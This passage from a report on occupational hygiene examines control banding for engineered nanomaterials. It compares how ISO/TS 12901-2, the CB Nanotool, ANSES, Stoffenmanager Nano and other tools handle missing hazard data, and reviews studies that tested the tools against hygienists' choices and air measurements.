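Under the 2014 edition, users should look for a safer substitute first, then rely on technical and organizational measures, and use masks and other personal protective equipment only as a last resort. If a control required by ordinary occupational hygiene is stricter than the one in the table, the stricter control applies.

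### Counting or ignoring existing controls

ISO describes two ways to use control banding. In **proactive use**, the user ignores any existing controls when setting the exposure band. Suppose chemists already weigh a powder in a fume hood. They estimate how much powder could get into the air without the hood, and then use the table to find the protection the task needs. If they counted the hood, they might get a low exposure band and find that the table recommends only general ventilation, which would be adequate only while they kept using the hood.

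Unlike proactive use, **retroactive use** gives an actual level of risk, because it accounts for the protection workers already have. The user estimates exposure with an algorithm that includes the fume hood and other factors that reduce exposure, then combines the result with the hazard band to get a risk level. If the risk is too high, the user examines further controls one at a time until it is acceptable, then draws up an action plan. ISO suggests retroactive use as a periodic check on controls that the user first chose proactively.

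The 2014 edition calls air measurements the best information for choosing an exposure band, when they are feasible, and ranks samples from a worker's own air above samples from the room. But a sample taken beside a running fume hood already includes the hood's effect, so a user who enters it in the proactive table would unintentionally count an existing control.

The last step is review, which ISO asks for at regular intervals and whenever new information appears. If a toxicity study comes out on a material that the user banded by assumption, the user has to check whether the evaluation still holds and whether the controls should become stricter or milder.

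### What the 2026 edition changed

ISO has withdrawn the 2014 edition. The main changes it lists for the second edition are to the annexes, website links and sources of hazard data. It lists no changes to the bands or the table, and the main headings of the implementation chapter are the same in both editions.

The largest change affects retroactive use. Annex A of the first edition, ISO's *Nanotechnologies* (2014), contained the exposure algorithm from Stoffenmanager, a tool that combines hazard banding with a model of how particles reach workers. According to the final draft of the revision, ISO's *Nanotechnologies* (2025), ISO removed this annex and kept the tool only as a reference. The new edition still calls for an exposure algorithm in retroactive use.

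The annexes now include two other methods, the Nanomaterial Risk Assessment from Malaysia's Department of Occupational Safety and Health and a modified banding scheme from the French cosmetics industry. The French scheme puts the highest acute toxicity on the same level as cancer, mutations, reproductive harm and allergy. ISO describes it as very practical but notes that the industry's data cover only cosmetic ingredients.

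In a new passage on incomplete data in the introduction, ISO accepts a "light approach" for a nanomaterial that an industry uses often and whose adverse effects in use are well described, even if the hazard hasn't been fully identified. ISO calls for a more complex tool when a material is rarely used but can be characterized in the laboratory. Experience is a reasonable substitute for some kinds of data, but a poor one for data on cancer, because cancer can take decades to appear.

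ISO also replaced the specification's list of definitions with a reference to its general vocabulary for nanotechnology. The old list defined "bulk material" and "analogous material", two terms that matter when a user bands an untested nanomaterial by comparison.

The criteria for each band are in the part of the document that ISO sells, at 159 Swiss francs for 31 pages. Without that text, readers cannot confirm that the criteria and the table above are unchanged.

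### When hazard data are missing

Both editions have the same general rule on missing data. Where there is little or no information about a particular hazard or exposure, users should make "reasonable worst-case assumptions" and choose controls to match, although ISO does not presume that a material is hazardous. ISO wants users to replace these assumptions with real information over time and adjust the controls accordingly.

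For a material with no hazard data, this rule most naturally means assuming the worst case, which is hazard band E. The word "reasonable" leaves some room for judgement. A chemist who has seen under an electron microscope that the particles are round does not have to assume they are fibres. But round particles could still cause genetic damage, which HSE's scheme puts in band E, so their shape alone does not justify a lower band.

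Often the user has data on the parent material but none on the nanomaterial. Since the two can differ, a cautious user could move up a band or more instead of copying the parent's band. The size of that step matters a great deal, as an example in exposure band 2 shows. If the parent material is in hazard band B, the possible results are:

| Treatment of the parent material's band | Hazard band | Control band |
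|---|---|---|
| Copy it | B | CB 1, general ventilation |
| Go up one band | C | CB 3, such as a fume hood |
| Go up two bands | D | CB 4, such as a glovebox |
| Ignore it and assume the worst | E | CB 5, a glovebox and a specialist |

ISO's rules for assigning a nanomaterial to a hazard band are in clause 7.2.2, which is part of the paid text. Only that clause could confirm whether band E is compulsory when there are no data, how far above the parent material's band a user must go, and in what order the user considers solubility, fibrous shape, toxicity data and analogous materials.

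The order of the checks can change the hazard band. The 2014 definition says an analogous material belongs to the same chemical category, with a similar composition or crystal structure and documented similarities in physical and chemical properties. A user who starts by comparing the material with an analogous one, and finds that a compact form of the substance is nearly harmless, might give a fibrous form the same low band. Given the record of asbestos, shape is too important to leave until after the comparison. Solubility is also worth checking early, because if a particle dissolves quickly in the body, data on the dissolved substance become more relevant and the particle's size and shape matter less.

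ANSES takes a similar approach in its tool for nanomaterials, which ISO cites in both editions. The user assigns a new product to a hazard band by comparing it with known or similar products, then considers workplace exposure. The resulting control band sets the minimum collective protection, such as ventilation, which protects everyone present. ANSES considers the tool particularly suitable for small firms that cannot measure particles or commission long toxicity studies. It advises against using the tool for very dilute materials or very large amounts.

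ANSES gives the detailed sequence of questions in its 2010 expert report, but its summary warns that users who make the comparison without enough knowledge of chemistry, toxicology and nanomaterials can make false assumptions and choose unsuitable protection, which may put workers at risk. An obvious way to do this is to choose the wrong "similar" product. The comparison would still produce a definite hazard band, and nothing in the result would show that the band was based on a guess.

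### An untested powder in band E

The three chemists from the CB Nanotool example had 50 milligrams of a powder whose toxicity nobody had tested. Under the worst-case reading of ISO's rule, the powder is in hazard band E. The table then gives CB 4 in exposure band 1 and CB 5 in exposure bands 2 to 4. Both control bands require full containment, such as a glovebox, and CB 5 also requires a specialist to review the work.

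This is slightly stricter than the CB Nanotool, which recommends containment without a specialist when every answer is unknown. The two procedures differ more in how far the chemists can relax the controls. With the CB Nanotool, they could move from a glovebox to a fume hood by showing that the powder was not very dusty. Under ISO's procedure, showing this, using less powder or mixing it into a liquid could at best remove the need for a specialist's review, because every exposure band requires at least full containment for a material in hazard band E.

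Evidence about the hazard would help users more. In exposure band 2, evidence that put the powder in hazard band D would remove the need for a specialist, evidence for band C would allow a fume hood, and evidence for band B would allow general ventilation. The worst-case default therefore gives users a strong reason to look for toxicity data, whereas under the CB Nanotool's 75% rule they often have more reason to measure dust.

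However, three chemists with 50 milligrams of powder are not going to commission a toxicity study, so their realistic option is to look up the parent material or an analogous one. The rules in clause 7.2.2 determine how much credit they get for this, and may be the most important part of the specification for small users.

### Two finishes in a Portuguese textile factory

Ramos and Almeida report how the 2014 procedure worked at a company that finishes knitted fabrics. The company treated cotton with a mosquito repellent and an antibacterial finish, both containing nanomaterials. Both arrived in cans as suspensions in water. Four workers opened, weighed and moved the products, mixed them with water and ran the stenter, a machine that heats the fabric to fix the products to it.

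The safety data sheets listed the products' known hazards. The mosquito repellent had one hazard statement, for serious eye irritation, and Ramos and Almeida put it in hazard band B. The antibacterial finish had statements for serious eye damage, harm if swallowed and harm if inhaled, and they put it in band C. The finish was also very toxic to aquatic life, but the method does not cover environmental effects.

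Ramos and Almeida assigned exposure band 2 to most tasks because the workers handled more than a litre of liquid that was unlikely to form an aerosol. They assigned exposure band 1 to the production stage because they judged exposure there to be low. The table below gives their results. The last column, which they did not include, applies the same control table to hazard band E.

| Product and task | Hazard band | Exposure band | Control band | Control band if the hazard band were E |
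|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquito repellent: weighing, transport, preparation | B | 2 | CB 1 | CB 5 |
| Mosquito repellent: production | B | 1 | CB 1 | CB 4 |
| Antibacterial finish: weighing, transport, preparation | C | 2 | CB 3 | CB 5 |
| Antibacterial finish: production | C | 1 | CB 2 | CB 4 |

General ventilation was enough for the mosquito repellent, and the company already had all the recommended measures. Workers also wore protective glasses, butyl rubber gloves and protective clothing, and a mask when the product gave off vapour. The antibacterial finish needed a ventilated booth or similar enclosure for most tasks and local extraction at the stenter. The company planned to make the more expensive improvements later, so it had probably not yet installed some of this equipment.

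The hazard bands are the weak point because Ramos and Almeida took them from the hazard statements for the products as a whole. They do not identify the nanomaterials or cite any toxicity data on them. The suppliers revealed the presence of nanomaterials only indirectly, without explicitly mentioning them in the safety data sheets or product information. The product information for one listed the rest of its composition as a company secret.

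Those statements have little to do with inhaling nanomaterials, the risk that ISO designed the procedure for. The mosquito repellent is in band B because it irritates the eyes. Only one of the health statements for the antibacterial finish is about inhalation. The safety data sheets would have looked the same if nobody had studied what the nanomaterials do in the lungs.

The bands that Ramos and Almeida chose can be defended. European suppliers must by law classify their products, so the lack of a more serious hazard statement is some evidence that the ingredients are not very toxic. The nanomaterials might also have been common and well studied. The products were liquids and the workers were unlikely to inhale much, but the exposure bands already account for that, so it should not lower the hazard bands as well.

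That evidence would be stronger if the suppliers had shown that they had considered the nanoscale form, but data sheets that do not mention nanomaterials don't show this. Ramos and Almeida describe ISO's rule on worst-case assumptions but do not apply it to the unidentified nanomaterials. In effect, they treat missing data as an absence of hazard. For weighing the mosquito repellent, this led to general ventilation, whereas the worst-case assumption would have led to full containment with a specialist. The workers were not necessarily in danger, since Ramos and Almeida report no air measurements and the nanomaterials may have been harmless.

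ISO leaves it to manufacturers and importers to determine whether a product contains nanomaterials and to say so in the safety data sheet. If they don't, the employer may never learn that worst-case assumptions are needed. This company knew that nanomaterials were present and could have asked its suppliers what they were before it accepted band B or C.

Ramos and Almeida call the lack of information in safety data sheets a major issue and recommend that the company measure workers' exposure. They note that since January 2023, European Union rules have required safety data sheets to include information on nanoforms. An employer should now at least learn from the sheet that a nanomaterial is present, but if nobody has tested the material, the hazard band will still depend on an assumption.

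## Choosing a tool: how each one treats missing data

Ramos and Almeida could assign a mild control to the mosquito repellent only because they treated the gaps in its safety data sheet as if they were favorable results. Other tools have explicit rules for such gaps, but the rules differ so much that the same few grams of powder can need a fume hood under one tool and a glovebox plus a specialist under another.

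*Review of Screening Risk Assessment Methods for Nanomaterials* (Arvidsson, Furberg and Molander, 2016) identified 20 methods for roughly ranking the risks of nanomaterials, most of them aimed at workplaces. The most useful comparison of the methods based on control banding is *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles* (Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues at NIOSH, 2018), which applied the eight tools then available to the same six materials.

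### What each tool does with a blank

| Tool | Treatment of missing hazard data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CB Nanotool | An unknown factor gets 75% of the points for the worst rating | Four risk levels |
| ISO/TS 12901-2 | Highest hazard band; one or more bands above the parent material if only its data exist | Five control bands |
| ANSES (France) | Same as ISO | Five control levels |
| Stoffenmanager Nano (Netherlands) | The parent material's hazards decide; if those are unknown too, highest hazard band | High, medium or low priority |
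| GoodNanoGuide (online guide) | A separate group for "unknown properties", above the groups for known materials | Four control levels |
| NanoSafer (Denmark) | The user combines physical properties with whatever toxicity data the safety data sheet contains | Five risk levels |
| European Commission guidance | No toxicity data needed; the particles' shape and persistence in the body decide | Four risk levels |
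| Precautionary Matrix (Switzerland) | The user can enter "not known" for reactivity and for stability in the body | A score; above 20 means that precautions are needed |

Dunn and colleagues, who applied ISO's 2014 edition, describe how its banding rules handle missing data. A material without hazard data goes into band E. A user who relies on data for the parent material should add one or more bands to the parent's band.

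Stoffenmanager Nano assigns the worst case less often. It provides suggested hazard bands for 19 common nanomaterials, and for any other nanomaterial the user starts from the parent material. The highest band applies only if the parent's band is unknown, or if nobody has assessed whether the material causes cancer, mutations and harm to reproduction or development.

The European Commission's guidance avoids most problems with missing data by leaving out toxicity. This makes it quick to use, but users can't enter the result of a cancer study, good or bad. The guidance also has no "unknown" option for dustiness, so when Dunn and colleagues found no published dustiness data for two of their materials, graphene and cellulose, they entered "high" for both. For NanoSafer, which takes a number for dustiness, they gave both materials the value for carbon nanotubes, the dustiest material for which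 they had data.

A tool can also have a rule for missing data by accident. *NanoSafe III* (Buitrago, Novello and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happened at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, which has its own decision tree with three hazard bands, H1 to H3. Researchers who worked with biomaterials, organic polymers or coated inorganic particles found no questions that fitted their materials, so they had to answer "no" or "I do not know" to every question, and the tree put them all in H2. The EPFL team considered this a mistake and added questions for these materials.

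The revised tree also applies a worst-case rule to fibre length. Durable nanofibres longer than 5 micrometres belong in H3, because the lung's scavenger cells cannot clear them. Shorter ones get H2 only if a controlled production process guarantees that none exceeds that length. Missing data therefore counts fully against the material where the danger is well understood, which seems more sensible than treating all missing data alike.

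### Six materials at 50 grams a day

Dunn and colleagues used the same task for every material, so that only the material could change the result. Up to five workers in a small production facility handled about 50 grams of dry powder a day, for up to four hours, five days a week. The six powders were amorphous silica, titanium dioxide, silver, single-walled carbon nanotubes, graphene (flat sheets of carbon one atom thick) and cellulose. The researchers searched safety data sheets, toxicology databases and official guidance, and entered "unknown" where they found nothing and the tool allowed it.

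| Tool (highest level) | Silica | Titanium dioxide | Silver | Carbon nanotubes | Graphene | Cellulose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB Nanotool (RL4) | RL2 | RL3 | RL3 | RL4 | RL3 | RL3 |
| ISO (CB 5) | CB 5 | CB 5 | CB 5 | CB 5 | CB 5 | CB 5 |
| ANSES (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GoodNanoGuide (4) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| European Commission (4) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NanoSafer (5) | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
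| Stoffenmanager Nano (high) | High | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Precautionary Matrix (above 20) | Above 20 | Above 20 | Above 20 | Above 20 | Above 20 | Above 20 |

The Stoffenmanager Nano row is adjusted for how long and how often people do the task. Without that adjustment, all six materials are high priority. For NanoSafer, the paper's discussion puts silica at level 4, but its detailed results give level 2.

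The tools mostly agreed on exposure, as expected with a fixed task, so the differences between materials came largely from the hazard assessment. ISO and ANSES each gave the same result for all six powders. A company handling all of them would learn from either tool that each powder needs full containment and a specialist, but not which to deal with first.

The six materials reached ISO's band E for different reasons. Silica, titanium dioxide and cellulose each had at least one documented property that the researchers rated E. For titanium dioxide, that property was carcinogenicity, because the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies it as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Silver had no rating worse than C and graphene none worse than B, so the rules for missing data must have put them in E. The table gives CB 5 in both cases, so a user who sees only that result cannot tell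 a suspected carcinogen from a material placed in E because data were missing.

Dunn and colleagues also looked for studies in which rats inhaled the materials repeatedly, and found some for silica, titanium dioxide, silver and multi-walled carbon nanotubes. Harm appeared at concentrations below 20 milligrams per cubic metre, which corresponds to hazard band D. For silver, band D would reduce the control from CB 5 to CB 4, which is full containment without the specialist's review. The worst-case default here was one band stricter than the inhalation data indicated, although those data cover only one kind of harm.

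The CB Nanotool separated the materials more, partly because of dustiness. Every powder got 50 probability points for amount, frequency and duration. Carbon nanotubes got another 30 for high dustiness, which brought them to 80 and RL4. Graphene had the same severity score as the nanotubes, 60, but its dustiness was unknown, so it got 75% of the 30 points, reached 72.5 and stayed at RL3. Giving unknowns 75% of the points instead of full points decided the control for three of the six materials. With full points, graphene and cellulose would both have scored 80 and needed a specialist. Silica would have moved from RL2 to RL3, because full points for its unknown surface reactivity, shape and diameter would alone have raised its severity score from 45.5 to 53, in the high band.

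Silica was at RL2 because the researchers found evidence that the nanoscale form does not cause cancer, mutations, reproductive harm or skin problems, which kept its severity score in the medium band. Under ISO, a single E rating outweighs any number of favourable findings, and the same researchers rated silica E for cancer, possibly because their sources for that rating covered other forms of silica.

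### Why documented hazards ranked below unknown ones

The GoodNanoGuide results seem backwards. Carbon nanotubes inflame the lungs of rats and titanium dioxide is a suspected carcinogen, yet both got a milder control than cellulose.

The cause is how the guide groups materials. The matrix on nanoHUB, the research website that hosts the guide, puts materials known to be inert in group A, materials whose reactivity and function people understand in group B, and materials with unknown properties in group C. Groups B and C differ in how much is known, so no finding about harm can move a material from B to C. The controls for loose powder are as follows.

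| Time spent on the task | A: known to be inert | B: understood | C: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (under 4 hours a day, 2 days a week) | Engineering controls | Engineering controls | Containment |
| Medium (4 to 6 hours, 3 to 5 days a week) | Engineering controls | Containment | Specialist advice |
| Long (6 hours or more, 3 to 5 days a week) | Engineering controls | Containment | Specialist advice |

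Dunn and colleagues used the "medium" row and put titanium dioxide and carbon nanotubes in group B because NIOSH had published a bulletin on each. They put the other four in group C for lack of data, even though rat inhalation studies existed for two of them, silver and silica. Whether a material counts as "unknown" in this tool therefore depends on how far the user searches and which documents the user accepts.

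The arrangement has some merit, because the top level is advice from a specialist, and people need that more for a material nobody understands than for one with a NIOSH bulletin. But this can't justify the first row. Suppose a laboratory handles an unknown loose powder in a glovebox for a few hours a week, then learns that it behaves like carbon nanotubes. The material moves from group C to group B, and the matrix now allows a fume hood. Under the CB Nanotool or ISO, the same finding would leave the control unchanged or make it stricter. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the guide's minimal assessment of hazard may limit its usefulness.

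### Comparison with proposed exposure limits

No regulator had set a limit for any of the six nanomaterials, but research bodies had proposed limits for some. Dunn and colleagues matched each proposed limit to the control that should keep airborne dust below it. They assumed that a fume hood or other local exhaust ventilation can hold dust to 10 to 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, and containment to 1 to 10. A limit below 1 microgram per cubic metre calls for a specialist.

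| Material | Control implied by the proposed limits | Tools that gave the same control | Tools that gave a stricter one | Tools that gave a milder one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silica | Local exhaust ventilation | CB Nanotool, NanoSafer | GoodNanoGuide, European Commission, ISO, ANSES | None |
| Titanium dioxide | Local exhaust ventilation | None | All six | None |
| Carbon nanotubes | Local exhaust ventilation or containment, depending on the limit | GoodNanoGuide (for the stricter limits) | The other five | None |
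| Silver | Specialist advice | GoodNanoGuide, European Commission, ISO, ANSES | None | CB Nanotool, NanoSafer |

Stoffenmanager Nano and the Precautionary Matrix are missing here because they do not assign controls. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the tools generally give prudent advice when data are limited.

The comparison supports that conclusion only weakly for ISO and ANSES. A tool that gives every material the strictest control cannot fall short of any limit, so it would pass this test even if its hazard bands were meaningless. The results for the other tools are more informative, but they cover only four materials. The limits are also uncertain, and those for carbon nanotubes differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

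Silver is the one clear case of too little protection. The CB Nanotool gave it RL3 (containment), although the proposed limit is below 1 microgram per cubic metre. In the table, NanoSafer also gives silver too little protection, but Dunn and colleagues write that its advice matched or exceeded the limit, perhaps because it adds a respirator to the enclosure.

The CB Nanotool gave silver a severity score of only 56 because the answers for bulk silver on cancer, skin hazard and asthma were reassuring, and because the tool adds up many factors, so strong toxicity in one respect earns few points. The 75% rule did not change the result, since giving every unknown full points would have raised the score to about 70, still in the high band and still RL3. Low dustiness kept the probability score at 57.5. High dustiness would have raised it to 80 and the control to RL4.

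Despite the shortfall, the CB Nanotool's advice for silver would be adequate in practice if a good glovebox keeps the air well below 1 microgram per cubic metre. However, Dunn and colleagues point out that nobody had fully validated the concentrations they assumed for each type of equipment. Under ISO, the equipment for silver would also be full containment, with a specialist to review it.

### How the outputs respond to better data

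Two tools that agree on one task could still diverge when the inputs change. Sanchez Jimenez, Varet and colleagues (2016) tested this in *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials* by varying the hazard and exposure data in NanoSafer, Stoffenmanager Nano, the CB Nanotool and the Precautionary Matrix. The tools' hazard and exposure results differed from each other and from experimental data. Some tools required hazard information that was not always in the safety data sheet, so users had to rely on expert judgement. The researchers still consider the tools valuable for finding the areas that need attention first, but they want better estimates of how well ventilation works and how high temperatures affect emissions.

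Gao, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative differences between common control banding tools for nanomaterials*, used seven real tasks at three Chinese factories that made nanoscale iron oxide, aluminium oxide and calcium carbonate. Their eight tools were mostly the same as those in the NIOSH comparison, with a Dutch guide called IVAM in place of GoodNanoGuide. The best performers on each point were:

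- share of the required information that users could find: ANSES, the European Commission guidance and IVAM;
- response to changes in exposure: the CB Nanotool, Stoffenmanager Nano and the European Commission guidance;
- agreement of the hazard band with toxicity data: the CB Nanotool, ANSES and the European Commission guidance;
- agreement of the exposure score with air measurements: Stoffenmanager Nano, the CB Nanotool and NanoSafer.

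The first result may be consistent with the NIOSH comparison, even though ISO and ANSES needed the most complete hazard data there. Gao and colleagues measured the share of questions that users could answer, which can be high even for a long questionnaire. Their materials were also fairly ordinary, and users would have to leave many more questions blank for a new compound.

Gao and colleagues asked 20 experts how to score the tools, then rated the CB Nanotool, Stoffenmanager Nano and NanoSafer highest overall. The total scores deserve some scepticism because they give nine very different qualities equal weight. To compare results between tools, Gao and colleagues divided each risk level by the tool's maximum, so that level 4 out of 5 becomes 0.8. This treats the levels as evenly spaced. Arvidsson and colleagues advise caution with such calculations because the levels on these scales only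 give an order.

The largest set of tests is in the OECD's *Evaluation of Tools and Models for Assessing Occupational and Consumer Exposure* (2021). The project started with 23 workplace tools, 13 made for nanomaterials and 10 for conventional chemicals, and compared the predictions of 15 of them with measurements. According to SAICM Knowledge's *Evaluation Tools and Models Used for Assessing Environmental Exposure to Manufactured Nanomaterials*, the OECD's projects compiled 54 tools in all, including tools for consumers and the environment, and recommended 10 workplace tools or judged them suitable.

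Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that follows chemicals policy, summarizes the projects as concluding that most existing models tend to overestimate exposure because their designers built in precaution. It also reports that high-quality measurements were scarce and covered very few situations, which hampered the testing. The same shortage limited the OECD's tests of consumer tools to a few case studies.

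If exposure estimates already lean high, assuming a worst-case hazard band adds more caution. Under ISO, the added caution makes little difference for an untested powder, because the standard requires full containment for hazard band E at every exposure band. In the CB Nanotool, the choice between a fume hood and a glovebox often depends on the exposure score, so users who enter "unknown" for dustiness may well get more protection than they need.

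### Matching the tool to the work

The CB Nanotool is probably the best choice for a research laboratory with small amounts of many new powders. A well-documented safety data sheet should contain much of the information it requires, and Dunn and colleagues note that users can easily see which factor drove the result and try out changes. It suits people who know some occupational hygiene but are not toxicologists. It is less reliable for a material with one severe hazard and otherwise reassuring answers, so a known carcinogen or a material with a very low proposed limit needs a separate check.

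The tool is less suitable for factory quantities because its highest quantity category starts below 1 gram. The same is true of the European Commission guidance and the Precautionary Matrix, whereas ISO's highest category starts above 1 kilogram of powder.

The ISO and ANSES tools also require more expertise. Users have to find and interpret figures such as the dose that kills half the test animals, whereas the CB Nanotool mostly needs answers of "yes", "no" or "unknown". Buitrago and colleagues say the ANSES tool is for chemical safety specialists with some knowledge of nanomaterials and their toxicity, while ANSES recommends it to small firms that cannot measure particles. A small firm with a well-trained safety officer can fit both descriptions, but one without such a person would probably get CB 5 or its equivalent for every material, or wrongly convince itself that a comparison material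 is suitable.

NanoSafer is worth the effort for a powder process if the employer knows the details of the room. The user enters the room's size and air changes per hour, the energy of the process and the amount of powder per work cycle. NanoSafer then calculates exposure over 15 minutes and eight hours, both close to the work and farther away. Stoffenmanager Nano has a similarly detailed exposure model that can include existing ventilation and protective equipment. It ranks tasks by priority, so it is most helpful to a company that has many tasks and must decide where to spend money first.

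The Institute of Occupational Medicine's *Improved and validated occupational exposure models of release, exposure, dispersion and transfer* calls the CB Nanotool relatively crude and these two more advanced. That is a fair description of how they treat exposure, but a better model of how dust spreads through a room doesn't fill a gap in the toxicity data. Arvidsson and colleagues also argue that a screening method is more useful when it doesn't need much data.

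The remaining three tools are for quick first assessments. The European Commission guidance produces a control from very little information and did not fall short of any proposed limit in the NIOSH comparison. However, it ranked titanium dioxide below amorphous silica, and persistence and shape alone do not obviously explain that ranking. GoodNanoGuide is even simpler. It is acceptable for a material in group C but a poor choice for one with a documented hazard. The Precautionary Matrix covers the environment as well as workers, but it indicates only whether a business needs to take specific precautions. All six materials scored above 20 with "not known" entered for both reactivity and stability, so the matrix would not have helped to choose between them.

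Users of any of these tools will often start from a safety data sheet, and many of these sheets are poor. Buitrago and colleagues cite an evaluation of 67 sheets for commercial nanomaterials that found 36% unreliable about the nanomaterial and another 36% only partly reliable. A sheet copied from the parent material is worse than an empty one, because the user enters "no" where the correct answer is "unknown", and the tool then doesn't apply its rules for missing data.

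Dunn and colleagues recommend running more than one tool and recording the source of every input. The three chemists with 50 milligrams of untested powder could do this in a few minutes. In GoodNanoGuide, their weekly task falls in the "short" row and the powder in group C, so the result is containment, as it is with the CB Nanotool. ISO's worst-case band adds a specialist in all but the lowest exposure band. All three tools therefore lead to a glovebox, and the chemists only have to decide whether to pay for the specialist.

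## Checking that the recommended controls protect workers

The chemists now have a glovebox because three tools recommended one, but the tools share many assumptions, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a glovebox is right. Better tests compare a tool's advice with the controls an experienced hygienist would choose, measure the air while people work, or follow the workers' health for years. The controls are meant to protect health, but almost all the evidence comes from the first two kinds of test, and most of it concerns the CB Nanotool.

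### Agreement with hygienists

Paik and colleagues made the first comparison between the tool's results and controls that hygienists had already chosen by professional judgement. They used their five pilot operations, four at Livermore and one at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and reviewed each on site with the researchers who ran it before comparing the controls.

| Operation | Severity | Probability | Tool's result | Control in place |
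|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing and mixing metal nanoparticles for foams | 65 | 75 | Containment | Glovebox |
| Making ceramic nanoparticles in a flame | 45 | 75 | Fume hood | Fume hood |
| Growing carbon nanotubes on a surface | 60 | 55, overridden to the lowest band | Fume hood | Closed furnace |
| Milling and pressing ceramic nanoparticles | 57.5 | 75 | Containment | Fume hood |
| Drying a sample of uranium dioxide | 66.25 | 65 | Containment | Enclosed chamber |

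The tool's recommendations matched the hygienists' for three operations. The nanotubes had more protection than the tool recommended, but their furnace had hydrogen flowing through it and had to be closed anyway. Only the ceramic powders had too little protection. Workers weighed them in a fume hood, milled them with a solvent for several hours, then pressed and heated the mixture. Paik and colleagues concluded that the fume hood was inadequate and that the operation needed containment.

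The pilot's one finding of insufficient protection depended on an exposure limit that somebody could perhaps have looked up. The parent material's limit was marked "unknown", which added 7.5 of the 57.5 severity points. If the limit had been known and lenient enough to score nothing, severity would have been 50, which is in the medium band, and the fume hood would have been adequate.

Eastlake, Zumwalde and Geraci of NIOSH later searched for all studies of this kind. In *Can Control Banding be Useful for the Safe Handling of Nanomaterials?* (2016), they screened 235 records and found only two that had applied control banding to actual work with nanomaterials. These were the pilot and the 2009 paper by the same developers, which together covered 32 activities. The tool's recommendation matched the hygienist's judgment for 19 activities, was stricter for nine, including the ceramic milling,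 and was milder for four, including the nanotube furnace.

Eastlake and colleagues grouped the activities into four kinds and found that the tool tended to be stricter than the hygienists about nanomaterial waste. They suggest that users may have had to enter "unknown" for exposure to the waste, which would have raised the score. If so, the disagreement comes from the 75% rule and gives little information about the waste itself. The four activities where the tool was less strict matter more for safety, because if the hygienists were right, the tool would have given workers too little protection in one activity out of eight.

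The reviewers graded the overall evidence as very low in quality. Each study scored 8 out of 16 on a standard checklist for non-randomized studies, which they counted as a high risk of bias. Neither study explained why the hygienist had chosen a particular control, and neither measured the air to show that the control worked. Eastlake and colleagues still conclude that control banding could be an effective strategy when toxicity data are limited, but they do not conclude that it gives adequate protection in every workplace.

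Zalk and colleagues report two further counts from Livermore in their 2018 slides. The sets in this table overlap because the 32 activities include the five pilot operations.

| Activities | Same control | Tool stricter | Tool milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2008 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| NIOSH review | 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Livermore operations that hygienists evaluated | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Livermore activities with air sampling | 12 | 9 | 1 |

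In every set the tool matches the existing control a little more than half the time, and when they differ its recommendation is more often stricter, except in the tiny pilot. But this agreement is partly circular. A Livermore team that included an occupational hygienist set the tool's weights, and Livermore hygienists had chosen most of the controls that the developers then compared it with. Both groups relied on much the same literature and were cautious about the same gaps in it. The agreement shows that a spreadsheet can roughly reproduce one laboratory's professional judgement, but it cannot show that the judgement was correct. Reproducing it is still useful, given that most nanomaterial producers in a survey cited by Zalk and colleagues had done no basic risk assessment of their product in use.

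Livermore has since made the tool's recommendations mandatory, so a newly installed control there may now match the recommendation only because it has to.

The people who filled in the forms were also unusually well prepared. IOM reviewed several tools for a European research project and found that results varied widely when different users assessed the same scenario with the same tool. A manager who fills in the form alone may not reach the same answer as the developers would.

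### Measuring the air

Dunn and colleagues compared the tools' advice with proposed exposure limits, but did not measure workers' exposure. Finding out what workers breathe requires measuring the air in the laboratory.

Zalk, Paik and Chase (2019) report the largest such test of the CB Nanotool in *A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool*. They applied version 2.0 to 28 activities at two research institutions. There was no agreed way to measure exposure to nanoparticles, so they combined real-time particle counters with filter samples and microscopy to measure the mass and number of airborne particles and identify them. They compared the results with established exposure limits where these existed and with background levels otherwise. In all 28 cases, they judged the tool's recommended control sufficient to keep exposure at or below those values.

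Other accounts of this work give different numbers. The slides describe 21 activities that a third party sampled, apparently at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and 22 that Livermore's own hygienists sampled. The International Occupational Hygiene Association (IOHA, 2025) reports that the figure given at a 2018 workshop was 30 operations at Livermore. The conclusion is the same each time, but without a list of activities it is hard to tell how much these sets overlap.

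For some measurements, the slides show how the developers reached their verdicts. The hygienists placed instruments near the particle source, in the worker's breathing zone, and at a spot where they could measure the background level.

In one activity, people weighed carbon nanotubes and mixed them into a liquid. The tool assigned it RL3, which calls for containment. Filter samples from inside the fume hood, the worker's breathing zone and elsewhere in the room contained no detectable elemental carbon. The hygienists thought general ventilation would have been adequate, but recommended a fume hood because so much about nanotubes was uncertain. They recorded this as support for the tool's result, although their recommendation was one level less strict.

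In another case, workers machined light carbon foams, a task the tool rated RL2. A particle counter detected nothing above background, so general ventilation would again have been enough for the nanoparticles. The hygienists kept the local exhaust ventilation because the machining produced visible dust, probably of larger particles.

The third activity was stress, crash and explosive testing of nanotube specimens, also at RL2. The stress test did not noticeably raise the particle count, but putting the nanotubes into the enclosure roughly tripled it. This increase was a reason to use the control.

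These examples suggest that the developers counted a result as support whenever the recommended control gave enough protection, even if a milder one would have too. That standard is reasonable for safety, but excessive protection does not count as an error under it. In the third-party results, the measurements indicated that a milder control would be acceptable for three of the 21 activities.

The test is also harder to interpret because some activities did not use the control the tool recommended. Livermore's hygienists sampled 22 activities, and in nine of them the control in place was milder than the recommended one. If the readings were low there too, as the overall conclusion implies, the recommended control would also have protected workers and would probably have been stricter than necessary. In one activity the control was stricter than the tool required, so a low reading in the breathing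 zone would not show that the milder control was enough. Readings close to the source are more useful in that case because they give an idea of how much material the control has to contain.

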